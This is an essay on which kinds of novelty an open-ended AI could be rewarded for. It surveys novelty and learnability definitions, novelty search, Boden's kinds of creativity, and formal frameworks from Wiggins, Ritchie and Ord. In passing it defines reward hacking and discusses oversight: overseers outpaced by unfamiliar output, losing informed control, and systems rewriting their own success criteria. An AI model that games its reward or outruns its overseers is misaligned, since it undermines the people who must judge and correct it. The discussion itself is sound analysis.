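# What Kind of Novelty Should an Open-Ended AI Be Rewarded for Producing?

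## What does it mean to reward an AI for novelty?

An open-ended AI is a system whose designers want it to keep producing new things, with no final task to complete. These things can be proofs, designs, programs, behaviours or ideas, and researchers call all of them artifacts. The usual model is natural evolution. In a 2017 essay for the technology publisher O'Reilly, evolutionary-algorithm researchers Kenneth Stanley, Joel Lehman and Lisa Soros compared life on Earth to a single run of a program that is still producing new things after several billion years. An ordinary machine-learning program stops once it has found a solution or failed to find one.

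Designers steer learning systems with scores. In reinforcement learning, a program tries something, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts itself to make whatever earned a high reward more likely. Evolutionary algorithms get a similar effect through selection. They score a population of candidate programs with a formula called the fitness function, copy the best scorers with small random changes, and discard the rest. In both cases, the score is the only feedback the system receives. When a system scores well on the reward as written but fails to achieve the reward's purpose, researchers call this reward hacking.

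A novelty reward is a score that rises with some measure of newness, so an artifact's score falls as the system produces more like it. Most scores instead measure closeness to a fixed goal, such as games won or metres walked, and the same artifact gets the same score whenever it is evaluated. A system rewarded for novelty still needs overseers to judge its output and to correct or stop it when something is wrong. Overseers can be people or programs working on their behalf. Novelty makes their job harder because they have to judge things they have not seen before.

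### Novel and learnable

"New" needs a standard of comparison. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis et al., 2024) defines novelty relative to an observer, meaning anyone or anything that watches a system's artifacts arrive and tries to predict later ones. One of the paper's examples is a research student following another laboratory's work. The paper calls a system open-ended for an observer if its output is both novel and learnable, and defines both conditions by prediction error.

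Number the artifacts 1, 2, 3 and so on. After seeing the first t of them, the observer has some model of what the system does. Write ℓ(t, T) for the loss when that model predicts a later artifact T: a large number for a poor prediction, a small one for a good prediction. E stands for the average over chance. The system is novel if

for every t and every T > t, there is some T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].

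In words: freeze the observer's knowledge at any moment and pick any later artifact, and somewhere further on lies one that the frozen observer would predict even worse. A student who knows only Newton's mechanics will find Maxwell's equations hard to foresee, quantum mechanics harder, and current particle physics harder still. The system is learnable if

for every T and every t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

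For a fixed artifact T, an observer who has seen a longer history can always predict it better, just as reading a paper's predecessors makes the paper less surprising.

The table uses invented numbers to show how the conditions work together. Each row gives the losses of one observer, frozen after seeing either one artifact or three.

| System | Observer has seen | Loss on artifact 4 | Loss on artifact 5 | Loss on artifact 6 | Loss on artifact 7 |
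|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanging noise | 1 artifact | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Unchanging noise | 3 artifacts | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Ever-changing noise | 1 artifact | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Ever-changing noise | 3 artifacts | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Growing mathematics | 1 artifact | 6 | 5 | 8 | 10 |
| Growing mathematics | 3 artifacts | 3 | 2 | 5 | 7 |

A television that shows the same kind of random noise every evening fails on novelty. The observer's losses drop from 8 to 7 as it works out the odds for each pixel, but they are flat along each row, so the seventh evening is no harder to predict than the fourth. Once the observer has the odds exactly right, its losses also cannot fall any further. If the television instead switches each evening to an unrelated and odder kind of noise, it is novel but fails on learnability, because an observer who has watched three evenings predicts the seventh no better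 than one who has watched a single evening. Hughes and colleagues make the same two points using a noisy television with and without channel changes.

The mathematics passes within the range of the table. Its losses rise along each row except for a dip at artifact 5, which might be an easy corollary of artifact 4. The dip is allowed because novelty only requires that something harder appear later. The losses fall down each column because the earlier theorems help with the later ones. A finite table can't show that every artifact will be followed by a harder one, but Hughes and colleagues allow for systems that are open-ended only up to some time horizon. One of their examples is AdA, an agent that learns tasks in a simulated world with 25 billion task variants, where novelty began to level off after about a month of training.

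Whether a system counts as open-ended also depends on the observer. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of Go, is open-ended for an expert because it wins with moves that professionals would think improbable, and people improve by studying them. An oracle who already knew perfect play would find nothing new in a program of this type. An average player stops learning from it once its style becomes too strange to use, and from then on it is no longer open-ended for that player. This matters for oversight. Hughes and colleagues point out that when a system's artifacts outgrow human understanding, people lose informed control and the system also stops being open-ended for them.

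AlphaGo also shows that open-endedness does not require a novelty reward. Its training rewarded winning, a fixed goal, and it found new strategies by playing against itself. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in a position paper on the safety of open-ended agents, describe open-ended systems as adapting without an explicit goal, in contrast with AI that optimizes a fixed objective. That description fits many open-ended systems but not AlphaGo. A novelty reward also does not guarantee open-endedness. A program can collect a novelty reward for reaching new places in a maze until it has been everywhere, and then it has nothing interesting left to find. The definition of open-endedness describes a stream of output, and a novelty reward is one way of trying to produce it.

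### Why anyone would reward novelty

Although a fixed goal can yield new strategies, the best-known reason to reward novelty directly is that an ambitious goal misleads the search for ways to reach it. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) use the example of a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when the wearer pulls. A score based on how close the fingers are to being free would never favour pushing them together, which is the only way out. They call a score deceptive when increasing it leads to a dead end, and they expect more deception as goals become more ambitious, because the intermediate steps look less like the goal. For example, the first computers needed vacuum tubes, which nobody had developed with computers in mind.

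Some of the evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where users bred pictures by choosing which ones would have offspring. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, report that users bred recognizable cars, faces and butterflies, and that most of these pictures had near ancestors that looked nothing like them. Users who tried to breed a particular kind of image often failed. Picbreeder's algorithm also mostly failed when researchers gave it a finished Picbreeder image as its target.

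In one experiment, a search that rewarded simulated robots only for behaving differently from earlier ones solved a hard maze in 39 of 40 attempts, while a search that rewarded closeness to the exit solved it in 3 of 40. In another, the goal was to make two-legged walkers walk far. They travelled 4.04 metres on average with controllers from the novelty-driven search, compared with 2.88 metres with controllers from the goal-driven one.

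A maze is an easy test for this idea, though. In a later experiment on 360 randomly generated mazes, "different" meant a different final position, so a search that spread over all the positions in a small maze had a good chance of landing on the exit. Rewarding novelty again worked better than using the goal-based score, but every method did worse as the mazes grew, and none was reliable on more than a few of the mazes whose shortest route exceeded 80 steps. Lehman and Stanley say that novelty search is no panacea. The results show that rewarding closeness to a goal can work worse than not rewarding it, but they don't show that rewarding novelty will find any particular thing that people need.

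The natural objection to rewarding novelty is that most new things are worthless. Stanley and Lehman accept this. In passages of their 2015 book that appear in FoAM's reading notes, *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, they describe an imagined room of all possible images as filled mostly with television noise. Similarly, the philosopher Margaret Boden accepts in *Creativity in a Nutshell* that a computer could produce new combinations of ideas forever, but asks whether any of them would interest anybody.

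Stanley and Lehman answer that the world supplies its own constraints. Driving to work leaves more of the day free for other new things than crawling there does, so a search for novelty will tend to build on behaviour that respects how the world works rather than on nonsense. This is plausible for a robot constrained by walls and gravity. It is much weaker for text, pictures or hypotheses, where nothing limits nonsense unless someone adds a constraint. On Picbreeder, that constraint was human taste. Even for robots the constraint is loose. Stanley, Lehman and Soros concede in their O'Reilly essay that a search can keep generating new jittery movements almost forever without producing anything deeply interesting.

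Critics also object that novelty is just one more objective. Lehman and Stanley reply that an objective describes a region the search should reach, while novelty favours no region and depends only on where the search has already been. This distinction is fair when the question is how to search, but it helps an overseer less. A novelty reward is still a number that a system is optimized to raise, and the system can raise it in ways nobody wanted.

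### New and valuable, and new to whom

Psychologists ran into the problem of worthless novelty decades earlier. Still and d'Inverno's *A History of Creativity for Future AI Research* dates the modern science of creativity to a 1950 paper by J. P. Guilford, who considered a creative person simply someone with novel ideas. By 1953, the psychologist Morris Stein had added that some group must accept the work as tenable, useful or satisfying. Psychologists now call the combination of novelty and value the standard definition of creativity, and Simonton's *Taking the U.S. Patent Office Criteria Seriously* (2012) describes some version of it as by far the most common in the research literature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) notes that scholars often credit Kant with the idea because he remarked that "there can be original nonsense". Boden adds a third requirement,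 that the idea be surprising.

Still and d'Inverno do not accept that novelty is central to creativity. They point to the Lindisfarne Gospels, an illuminated manuscript from the early eighth century, which most people would call creative but which is better described as the high point of a tradition than as something new.

The value condition has its own problem, which a designer of rewards would inherit. An ingenious murder can be creative without being good. The philosopher Berys Gaut therefore requires only that a creative thing be good of its kind, as a device may be good as a method of torture. Alison Hills and Alexander Bird drop the value condition altogether. They argue that an elaborate torture device that kills its victims too quickly is no good even for torture, but may still be creative. Applied strictly, Gaut's condition would let an AI earn reward for an effective poison. The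 definition of Hughes and colleagues has the same problem, because "learnable" does not mean "beneficial". A series of increasingly ingenious frauds could satisfy both inequalities if each fraud taught an accountant something about the next.

Novelty also depends on whose history counts. Boden distinguishes ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that, so far as anyone knows, nobody has had before. Any idea that is new in history is also new to its producer, but the reverse does not hold. Boden imagines a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* comparing sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Shakespeare used the image first, but the girl has still been imaginative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Newton, whose calculus would be creative even if Leibniz had found it earlier.

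A reward can require that an artifact be new to the system or new in history. Comparing an artifact with the system's own past output is fairly easy, but it rewards rediscoveries. Checking that something is new in history means comparing it with everything anyone has done, which no one can do completely. Open-endedness adds a third standard, newness to an observer, which matters most for oversight. If a dangerous chemical shortcut appears in a forgotten journal, an overseer who has never come across it is no better placed to judge it than if the system had just invented it.

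### Safe to reward

A kind of novelty is safe to reward if a system can optimize it hard without outrunning the overseer's ability to notice and prevent harm. Sheth and colleagues offer a formula that makes part of this precise. Let h(A) be the harm that a future artifact A would do, and let M be the overseer's predictive model at time t. The estimated risk at that time is

R(A) = E[h(A) | M],

the average harm that the overseer expects, given what the overseer has seen so far. An artifact is acceptably safe if R(A) stays at or below some threshold ε. Their worry is about time. One artifact may fall under the threshold and a later one from the same system may exceed it, so a single inspection before release certifies very little.

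However, the formula measures only the overseer's estimate of harm, so it leaves out any harm the overseer cannot conceive of. A low R(A) is reassuring only to the extent that the overseer's model would register the harm if it were there. Learnability helps somewhat, because an overseer who keeps up will keep getting better at prediction. But the inequalities track how many artifacts the overseer has seen and ignore how long it takes to study them. A system that produces a thousand proofs a day could be perfectly learnable for a reader with unlimited time while its actual overseers fall further behind every week.

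A system may find something new that the rules of a domain already allow, combine familiar parts in an unfamiliar way, or change the rules that define what is possible. Overseers need to know which of these kinds of novelty are safe to reward, and prediction loss does not separate them, since any of them can raise it. They also need to know whether changing the space of possibilities is a special case or only more of the same difficulty, because people who want open-ended AI want exactly that kind of change. In the O'Reilly essay, Stanley, Lehman and Soros wrote that researchers had a good sense of how to keep finding what a search space contains, but did not really understand how to expand the space at the same time. Their example is that trees, which evolved as one solution to the problem of survival, made giraffes possible.

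## What kinds of novelty are there?

Researchers who study machine creativity usually sort novelty the way Boden did. Boden asked the psychological question of how people come to have ideas they have never had before, and proposed three ways, each producing a different kind of surprise. In this account, combining familiar ideas produces something surprising because it was unlikely, like an outsider winning a horse race. Exploring a familiar style of thinking produces ideas that surprise people who hadn't realized the style allowed them. Transforming a style of thinking produces the deepest surprise, an idea that had seemed impossible.

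### Combination, exploration and transformation

Combinational novelty, or recombination, is an unfamiliar combination of familiar ideas or parts. Examples include William Harvey's description of the heart as a pump and cartoonists' drawings of Ken Livingstone, London's first elected mayor, as a newt. Boden insists that the parts need an intelligible connection, since shaking marbles in a bag also produces combinations. The connection in the cartoons is clear to readers who know that Livingstone was fond of newts.

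An artifact has exploratory novelty if it is new but lies within an existing conceptual space, which is the set of artifacts allowed by the rules and assumptions of a domain such as a school of painting, a national cuisine or a theory of molecules. Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, compares the rules to a grammar, because anything made by following them fits the style, just as any string of words that follows English syntax is an acceptable sentence. Some spaces are soon used up, such as noughts and crosses, where people have made every possible move countless times. Chess also has a finite number of possible moves, but they are astronomically many.

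Exploration can be brilliant. Boden thinks it accounts for the vast majority of the historically new work by professional artists and scientists. *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025) classifies AlphaGo's move 37, which astonished experts but broke no rule of Go, as exploration.

An artifact has transformational novelty if it becomes possible only when someone changes the rules defining the space. Boden's example is benzene. If all organic molecules are strings of carbon atoms with two loose ends, benzene can't be a ring. The chemist Friedrich von Kekulé suggested that it was one, and this change to the rules opened up the chemistry of aromatic compounds.

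Boden likens exploration to driving with a road map. A driver who turns off the motorway may find a village that is new to them but was already on the map. Transformation changes the roads, whether slightly, by adding a lane, or drastically, by re-routing the motorway. Boden admits that no clear line separates exploration from transformation, which is one of several reasons to doubt that transformation is a separate kind of novelty.

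### The three kinds in geometry

Euclid's geometry, set out around 300 BC, rests on five postulates. The fifth, the parallel postulate, amounts to saying that through a point not on a given line, there is exactly one line parallel to it. The theorems that follow from these postulates make up a conceptual space with unusually clear borders.

Exploratory novelty is a new find within an existing system, such as Euclid's geometry. For example, in any triangle, one circle passes through the midpoints of the three sides and the three points where a perpendicular from a corner meets the opposite side, extended if necessary. This followed from Euclid's postulates all along, but mathematicians noticed it only about two thousand years after him.

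In the 1630s René Descartes and Pierre de Fermat joined algebra to geometry by describing curves with equations. Both subjects were familiar and the link between them was new, so this looks like recombination. In its modern form, the method gives each point a pair of numbers, which turns the circle theorem into arithmetic. In a triangle with corners at (0, 4), (−2, 0) and (6, 0), the perpendicular from the top corner meets the base at (0, 0), and the midpoints of the sides are (2, 0), (−1, 2) and (3, 2). All four points are the same distance from (1, 1.75), about 2.02 units, so one circle passes through them. With letters in place of the numbers, the same calculation works for every triangle. The three midpoints determine the circle, so repeating the calculation for the other two perpendiculars shows that all six points lie on it.

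Changing the parallel postulate, Euclid's fifth, is an example of transformation. As *Study of classical and quantum phase transitions on non-Euclidean geometries* (2020) recounts, mathematicians spent two thousand years trying to prove it from the other four postulates. János Bolyai and Nikolai Lobachevsky independently settled the matter in the nineteenth century. According to *Extension of information geometry for modelling non-statistical systems* (2015), they altered the postulate to require more than one parallel to a line through a point outside it, and the resulting geometry was consistent. Because a consistent geometry can obey the first four postulates and deny the fifth, the fifth cannot be derived from the others, which exploring Euclid's own space had not shown.

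Changing the parallel postulate also changed results about other things, such as triangles. *Transformational Creativity in Science* (Schapiro, Black and Varshney, 2025), which offers a formal version of Boden's idea, gives the example of the rule that a triangle's angles add up to 180 degrees, which depends on that postulate. In the geometry of Bolyai and Lobachevsky, they add up to less. On a globe, where the straightest possible lines always meet, they add up to more. For example, a triangle with one corner at the North Pole and two on the equator, a quarter of the way around from each other, has three right angles, which add up to 270 degrees.

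Boden counts both altering a rule and dropping it as transformation, but the two have different effects. A mathematician who only drops the parallel postulate can prove fewer theorems, though the remaining ones hold in more geometries. Proving new theorems, such as that a triangle's angles sum to less than 180 degrees, requires replacing the postulate with a rival one. Something must also stay fixed, or the result is a different subject. *Universe of Thoughts* (2025), a framework for creative reasoning in language models, includes this constraint by separating the assumptions a model may change from the problem's requirements, which it must keep.

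### The same idea can arrive in different ways

Boden's three kinds of novelty classify how people produce ideas, not the finished ideas, so the same theorem can fall under different kinds. One person might derive the circle theorem from Euclid's postulates, which is exploration, while another might stumble on it when first trying to combine algebra with geometry, which is combination.

In 1733 the Italian mathematician Girolamo Saccheri assumed that the parallel postulate was false, hoping to reach a contradiction. He derived a series of results that mathematicians now recognize as theorems of non-Euclidean geometry, but he took them for absurdities that proved Euclid right. Saccheri had written down much of the content of a transformed conceptual space nearly a century before other mathematicians developed it, but his own thinking stayed in the old one.

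Even when we fully understand a process, it can be unclear which kind of creativity it involves. JAPE is a program that makes punning riddles by filling joke templates with suitable words ("What do you call a depressed train? A low-comotive"). In *Computer Models of Creativity*, Boden calls JAPE one of the best models of combinational creativity, but in a short article for the website IAI, she writes that it is "really doing exploratory creativity" because it searches the possibilities of its templates. Both descriptions are accurate, since the program combines words by following fixed rules.

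Boden also separates transforming an item from transforming a style. Karl Sims's graphics program evolves images while a person picks the parents. Its random changes can nest one image-making program inside another, so an image may look nothing like its parent. Boden agrees that these images are transformed but is less sure that the program produces new styles, because a style has to last long enough for someone to explore it, and the next mutation can destroy it. Sims's program may therefore fail on learnability, like the television that keeps switching to an unrelated kind of noise. The sculptor William Latham allowed only small changes, such as adjusting a number, and got images he could not have imagined that still looked like his work.

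This is a problem for anyone who wants to reward one of Boden's kinds. A score computed from finished artifacts would be the same for Saccheri and Lobachevsky if they had proved the same theorem. One alternative is to look at the method. *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (2025), a survey, sorts AI techniques by their dominant mechanism and matches each to the kind of creativity it should produce. This is a reasonable guide to a technique's purpose, but a system built to challenge assumptions may still produce an ordinary recombination.

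### Changing the description

Natural evolution has no thought processes to classify, so researchers in artificial life, who study living systems by building imitations of them, needed another test. In *Open-Endedness*, Banzhaf, Beslon and colleagues (2016) ask what an observer has to change in a description of the system to accommodate something new.

They use two layers of description. The model lists what is in the system, such as its types of creature, their properties and the ways they interact. The meta-model contains the concepts for building models. In a simulated meadow the model might include rabbits and grass, while the meta-model includes the general ideas of a living thing, an environment and an interaction. Banzhaf and colleagues then distinguish:

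- **Variation**, which stays within the model, such as a rabbit with longer ears.
- **Innovation**, which changes the model but uses the meta-model's existing concepts, such as the arrival of foxes and of a new relationship between foxes and rabbits.
- **Emergence**, which changes the meta-model itself. If the rabbits formed colonies that reproduced as units, an observer with no concept of a living thing made of other living things would have to add one.

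Only innovation and emergence count as open-ended events for Banzhaf and colleagues.

*Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them* (Taylor, 2018) keeps the three-way division and renames its parts exploratory, expansive and transformational novelty. Its examples involve simulated creatures that evolve bodies and movements. Limbs of a new length are exploratory. Legged walking might be expansive where creatures had only slithered, because forward movement on land is a concept already in the meta-model and walking is a new instance of it. Flight might be transformational.

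Unlike Banzhaf and colleagues, Taylor treats an endless supply of exploratory novelty as a form of open-endedness. A fixed space can be so large that evolution could not visit all its useful points within the lifetime of the universe. This concession to practice is sensible because users have little reason to care that a system must eventually run out of good designs if that will take at least a billion years.

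If we define novelty by description, we have to choose whose description to use. The Game of Life is a program in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. Its rules never change, so the programmer's model doesn't either. But people who watch it run soon need a word for "gliders", patterns that travel across the grid and appear nowhere in the code. Banzhaf and colleagues accept gliders as emergence but doubt that such a program can keep producing emergence, because its fixed code can't directly take up the new patterns as components. The example gives an overseer reason not to rely on the source code, which can stay the same while the concepts needed to understand the system's behaviour multiply.

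Physical systems can also behave in ways their designers' description doesn't cover, without anyone rewriting a rule. A team at the University of Sussex used an evolutionary algorithm to design oscillators, circuits that produce a regular signal, in real hardware. One circuit turned out to be a primitive radio that picked up a signal from a nearby computer monitor. Taylor (2021) explains in *Evolutionary Innovation Viewed as Novel Physical Phenomena and Hierarchical Systems Building* that physical parts have properties in several domains at once. The circuit board conducted current, as the designers wanted, but it also worked as an aerial, which they had not considered. Objects in a simulation usually have only the properties that somebody programmed, so they generally can't produce transformation this way.

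### Points off the line

In *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024), the philosopher Toby Ord measures novelty by its distance from known examples. Suppose a surveyor has measured the height of a landscape at only three grid points (x, y), which are (0, 1), (2, 1) and (6, 1), all on the line y = 1. Where could a fourth point be?

Ord's definitions use weighted sums of the known points, with weights that add up to 1. If the new point is such a sum with every weight between 0 and 1, estimating its height is interpolation. The point (4, 1) qualifies because it is half of (2, 1) plus half of (6, 1). If the sum needs a weight outside that range, it is extrapolation, as with (9, 1), which is 1.5 times (6, 1) minus 0.5 times (0, 1). If no weights produce the point, it is hyperpolation. The point (4, 3) is an example, because every known point has 1 as its second coordinate, so every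 weighted sum does too.

It seems hopeless to estimate the height in a direction where nobody has measured anything, but Ord shows that it can be done. Suppose the surveyor takes many more measurements along the line and finds that they all fit

height = √(x² + 1).

The 1 looks arbitrary. On the measured line, though, y² also equals 1, so the formula could be a special case of

height = √(x² + y²),

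which is simply the distance from (0, 0). The landscape would then be a cone, with the measured curve as a slice through it, and the height at (4, 3) would be √(16 + 9) = 5. People make the same leap when they see the curved patch of light that a lamp throws on a wall and picture the cone of light filling the room.

Infinitely many surfaces contain the measured curve, so the measurements don't prove that the landscape is a cone. For example, if the height never changes in the y direction, it is about 4.1 at (4, 3). Ord prefers the cone because the whole surface is simpler than the slice. When no whole is simpler than the slice, there may be no good reason to pick one answer.

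Ord thinks that hyperpolation is closely related to Boden's transformational creativity, and he names non-Euclidean geometry among the ideas that interpolation and extrapolation could not reach. In creative work, the unknown to be estimated is how good a new idea would be. This is easiest to judge when the idea is near, between or in line with known examples, and much harder when it lies outside that line. Ord presents this as a limit on what AI systems can create, but the people who judge their output face the same difficulty.

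### Where the schemes fail to match

The table shows the nearest equivalents.

| What is new | Boden | Banzhaf and colleagues | Taylor | Ord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An artifact that the existing rules and types already cover | Exploratory | Variation | Exploratory | Usually interpolation or extrapolation |
| A combination of known parts that adds no new type or relationship | Combinational | Variation | Exploratory | Interpolation for a blend, sometimes hyperpolation for a mixture of features |
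| A new type or relationship that existing concepts can describe | Combinational or transformational | Innovation | Expansive | Depends on the known examples |
| Something that requires a new concept | Usually transformational | Emergence | Transformational | Usually hyperpolation |

Taylor writes that exploratory, expansive and transformational novelty fit closely with Boden's exploratory, combinational and transformational creativity. But expansive novelty and combinational creativity match only roughly. Expansive novelty requires a change to the model, while Boden's combinations don't have to change it. Taylor's definition of exploratory novelty already includes recombining existing components, and one of the examples is a new combination of gene variants. Some combinations do change the model, though. In the 2021 paper, Taylor stresses that engineers make new devices by putting existing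 things together, and that new relationships between old parts can expand the space being searched. Descartes and Fermat did this when they joined two familiar subjects, algebra and geometry, which gave mathematicians a vast supply of curves that Euclid's lines and circles could not produce.

The geometry example can reverse Boden's ordering. Suppose the model is Euclid's five postulates, and the meta-model contains the concepts of point, line, parallel and postulate. Bolyai and Lobachevsky built a new model entirely from those concepts, so their geometry is expansive. Descartes and Fermat used equations, which are not in the meta-model, so their novelty is transformational. An observer whose meta-model also included the belief that only one geometry is possible would classify Bolyai and Lobachevsky's geometry as transformational too. Because the classification depends on the observer's meta-model,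 Taylor calls all the biological and simulated examples "potential" ones. A designer who wants to reward transformation more highly therefore has to choose a description first, and a sparse enough description will make almost anything look transformational.

Ord's scheme separates blending from mixing, and Boden's does not. Suppose the only known animals are a small, slow one at (0, 0) and a large, fast one at (1, 1). A medium animal of medium speed, at (½, ½), blends the two and is an interpolation. A large, slow animal, at (1, 0), mixes them, taking its size from one and its speed from the other. It only recombines known traits, but it counts as hyperpolation because it lies off the line through the known examples. Ord notes that sexual reproduction works by mixing and is not true interpolation. The schemes differ because Ord compares an artifact with past examples while Boden compares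 it with rules, and a design can be unlike every earlier example without breaking any rule.

The schemes also disagree about repetition. Banzhaf and colleagues judge novelty against the current model and meta-model. The first time separate organisms merge into a larger one, as when single cells gave rise to animals, observers have to add the concept of a merger to the meta-model. Later mergers fit the enlarged meta-model and no longer count as emergence. Taylor judges novelty against the description that applied when the system started, so every merger remains transformational. Taylor does this because each merger opens up new possibilities, even if something similar has happened before.

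In geometry, the second replacement for the parallel postulate, which allows no parallels, is as transformational as the first when judged against Euclid. But mathematicians already knew by then that the postulate could be replaced, so relative to their knowledge it may only be another example of a familiar type. A reward based on the current description counts each type of change only once, but somebody has to keep the description up to date. Using the starting description avoids that work, but it keeps rewarding a system that has learned to negate one assumption after another, long after observers have come to expect this.

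## Is transformation a separate kind, or recombination at a higher level?

Boden regards transformation as the deepest kind of creativity because it makes impossible ideas possible. But in Boden's *Précis of The creative mind* (1994), these ideas are impossible only relative to a particular conceptual space. If a larger space contains both the old space and the new one, moving from one to the other may be an ordinary search through the larger space, and transformation might not need its own reward. Several researchers have tried to settle the matter by formalizing Boden's idea.

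### Three sets of rules

The best-known attempt is *A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems* (Wiggins, 2006). It starts with a universe, the set of every possible artifact, finished or unfinished. Space rules define a domain's conceptual space by determining which of these artifacts belong to the domain. Search rules describe how a particular creator gets from the artifacts already considered to new ones. Evaluation rules are used to judge which artifacts are good.

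Wiggins separates space rules from search rules, which Boden had not done, because a style may permit things that a given artist cannot produce. An expert organist can harmonize a hymn tune in the style of Bach at sight, while a beginning student struggles, even though the same rules of harmony apply to both.

A small example shows how the rules interact. There are six ways to link four carbon atoms into one molecule, if we ignore hydrogen atoms and bond strength. These six skeletons are the finished artifacts in the universe. The space rule, adapted from Boden's benzene example, is that a skeleton can't contain a closed loop. The search starts with one atom and adds atoms one at a time to an end of the chain. The evaluation rule is that all four atoms must occupy equivalent positions, because we suppose that experiments on some substance have shown that they do.

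| Skeleton | Free of loops | Reached by attaching atoms at an end | Reached by attaching atoms anywhere | All atoms equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight chain | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| One atom linked to the other three | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Square | No | No | No | Yes |
| Triangle with one atom attached | No | No | No | No |
| Square with one diagonal | No | No | No | No |
| Square with both diagonals | No | No | No | Yes |

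The conceptual space contains two skeletons, a straight chain and a branched one, but the search finds only the straight chain. A chemist can reach the branched skeleton by attaching atoms anywhere, which changes the search rules but not the conceptual space.

Neither skeleton in the space passes the evaluation, so searching the space better will not help. Wiggins calls this conceptual uninspiration. The chemist could allow loops, as Kekulé did. Changing the space rule this way would permit the square, but in this example the search still could not reach it, because attaching new atoms one at a time never closes a loop. The search rules also have to allow a bond between two atoms already in the skeleton.

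A search can also break the space rules before anyone has changed them. If the chemist allows the extra bonds while loops are still forbidden, the search produces four forbidden skeletons, two of which pass the evaluation. Wiggins calls any departure from the conceptual space an aberration, a deliberately negative word that reflects people's frequent hostility to changes in an accepted style. When only some of the results are good, Wiggins suggests widening the space rules to admit the good ones and tightening the search rules to stop producing the rest.

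Wiggins counts a change to the space rules, the search rules or both as transformation, with the evaluation rules held fixed. Kekulé's ring was an improvement by a standard chemists already had, which was that a theory should explain their data. Wiggins mentions changing the evaluation rules as another possible remedy for conceptual uninspiration but leaves open how that would work. A system that can rewrite its own standard of success is more worrying for an overseer than one that changes only its space or search rules.

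### Searching through rule sets

Rules are written in some language, so a program can search through them as it searches through other artifacts. In the carbon example, choosing space rules means choosing which of the six skeletons to allow, so there are 2⁶ = 64 possible conceptual spaces, including the one that allows nothing. The "no loops" rule defines one of these spaces, and allowing the square as well defines another. Moving between them is a step in a search through conceptual spaces, just as attaching an atom is a step in a search through skeletons.

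The higher-level search needs its own three sets of rules, which define which expressions count as properly formed rules, how to get from one set of rules to another, and which changes are worthwhile. Wiggins's minimal test for a worthwhile change is whether the new rules give the system at least one new artifact that the original evaluation rules count as good. Allowing the square would pass if the search can reach it, but allowing only the triangle with one atom attached would fail. Since the higher-level search has the same parts as the lower-level one, Wiggins concludes that transformation is exploration at a higher level.

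Transformation can involve recombination but is not limited to it. A search through rule sets can recombine old rules, for example by taking all but one axiom from one mathematical theory and the last from another. It can also alter a rule or add one that nobody has used before.

The two levels also differ in difficulty. Six skeletons give 64 possible spaces, but 20 artifacts would give more than a million. Luke and Cronin accept in *Transformation Is All You Need* that transformation is a search at a higher level, but they expect it to be much slower than ordinary exploration and to need a different measure of success. A chemist can test one skeleton against the data, but judging a way of organizing the search may require examining many of the artifacts it produces. Two problems can have the same form without being equally hard, so Wiggins's result does not show that one reward will work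 for both levels.

Wiggins also distinguishes between the two. To transform a space, a creator must in some sense be aware of its own rules, because it has to represent them to search for alternatives. Wiggins treats breaking a rule by happy accident as a separate category, serendipity. Transformation therefore depends on the process, as in Boden's account, and Wiggins thinks an outsider often could not tell whether a creator had found something obscure in the old space, changed its search rules or changed the rules that define the space.

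### How small a change counts?

The idea that transformation is ordinary generation at a higher level is older than Wiggins's framework. Bundy (1994), in *What is the difference between real creativity and mere novelty?*, made the point informally and used it to question whether transformation deserves its special status. For example, a program can change the rules of group theory, a branch of algebra, simply by deleting one of its few axioms or adding a random formula. Most of the resulting theories will have no applications and few interesting theorems.

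Bundy compares this with theorem-proving programs at Argonne National Laboratory, which settled open mathematical conjectures without changing any axioms, sometimes after generating millions of intermediate formulas. If transformation always ranked above work within fixed rules, a random change to the axioms of group theory would rank above these proofs.

Bundy considers two repairs. One is to give more credit for work in a large, complex and little-explored part of a space, and to credit radical changes to a theory more than simple ones. The other is to ask whether the system reasons about its own methods while it works. But Bundy suspects that no purely computational definition will succeed, because the word "creativity" refers to aspects of many different processes.

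Wiggins's framework has the same difficulty with trivial changes. A change to the space rules might add only one artifact to the conceptual space. Unless that artifact is important in itself, it is hard to see why adding it should count for more than finding something extremely obscure under the old rules. Wiggins therefore calls Boden's boundary "ill-defined".

Ritchie's *A closer look at creativity as search* also finds a gap in the formal account. Wiggins's higher-level search classifies possible systems as acceptable, valuable or reachable, but the published versions never define what makes one system a transformation of another. Ritchie defines a revision as any different system that the higher-level search can reach from the current one, and a transformation as a revision that changes the ratings of what belongs to the domain. Changing only the search rules therefore no longer counts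 as transformation. Ritchie also lets a revision change the evaluation rules, which Wiggins had held fixed.

The ratings in Ritchie's version run from 0 to 1, since a text can be more or less recognizable as a story. This makes the definition precise but very easy to satisfy. A system that raises its rating of the square skeleton from 0.40 to 0.41 and changes nothing else has transformed its conceptual space. Ritchie acknowledges that a change to one element is enough, and suggests that people who think of transformation as radical may want to add a condition.

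In *Creativity and artificial intelligence*, Boden also accepts that the boundary between exploration and transformation is blurred. Exploration can include small adjustments to superficial constraints, and telling such an adjustment from a transformation is partly a matter of judgement. The distinction is clearer when the space is well defined, as in geometry, where everyone can see whether a postulate has changed.

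Luke and Cronin avoid the boundary by removing the rules that define the space. Their model uses only the probability that a creator will discover an artifact, given what the creator has already found. They say that benzene's ring was never invalid for Kekulé, but was so unusual that he was unlikely to see it. Transformation then means reorganizing the search so that unlikely artifacts become likely. This happens in everyday life, and their examples include telling a beginner to hold a golf club as if holding a bird. The account fits much of human problem-solving, but it gives up Boden's distinction between improbable and impossible ideas.

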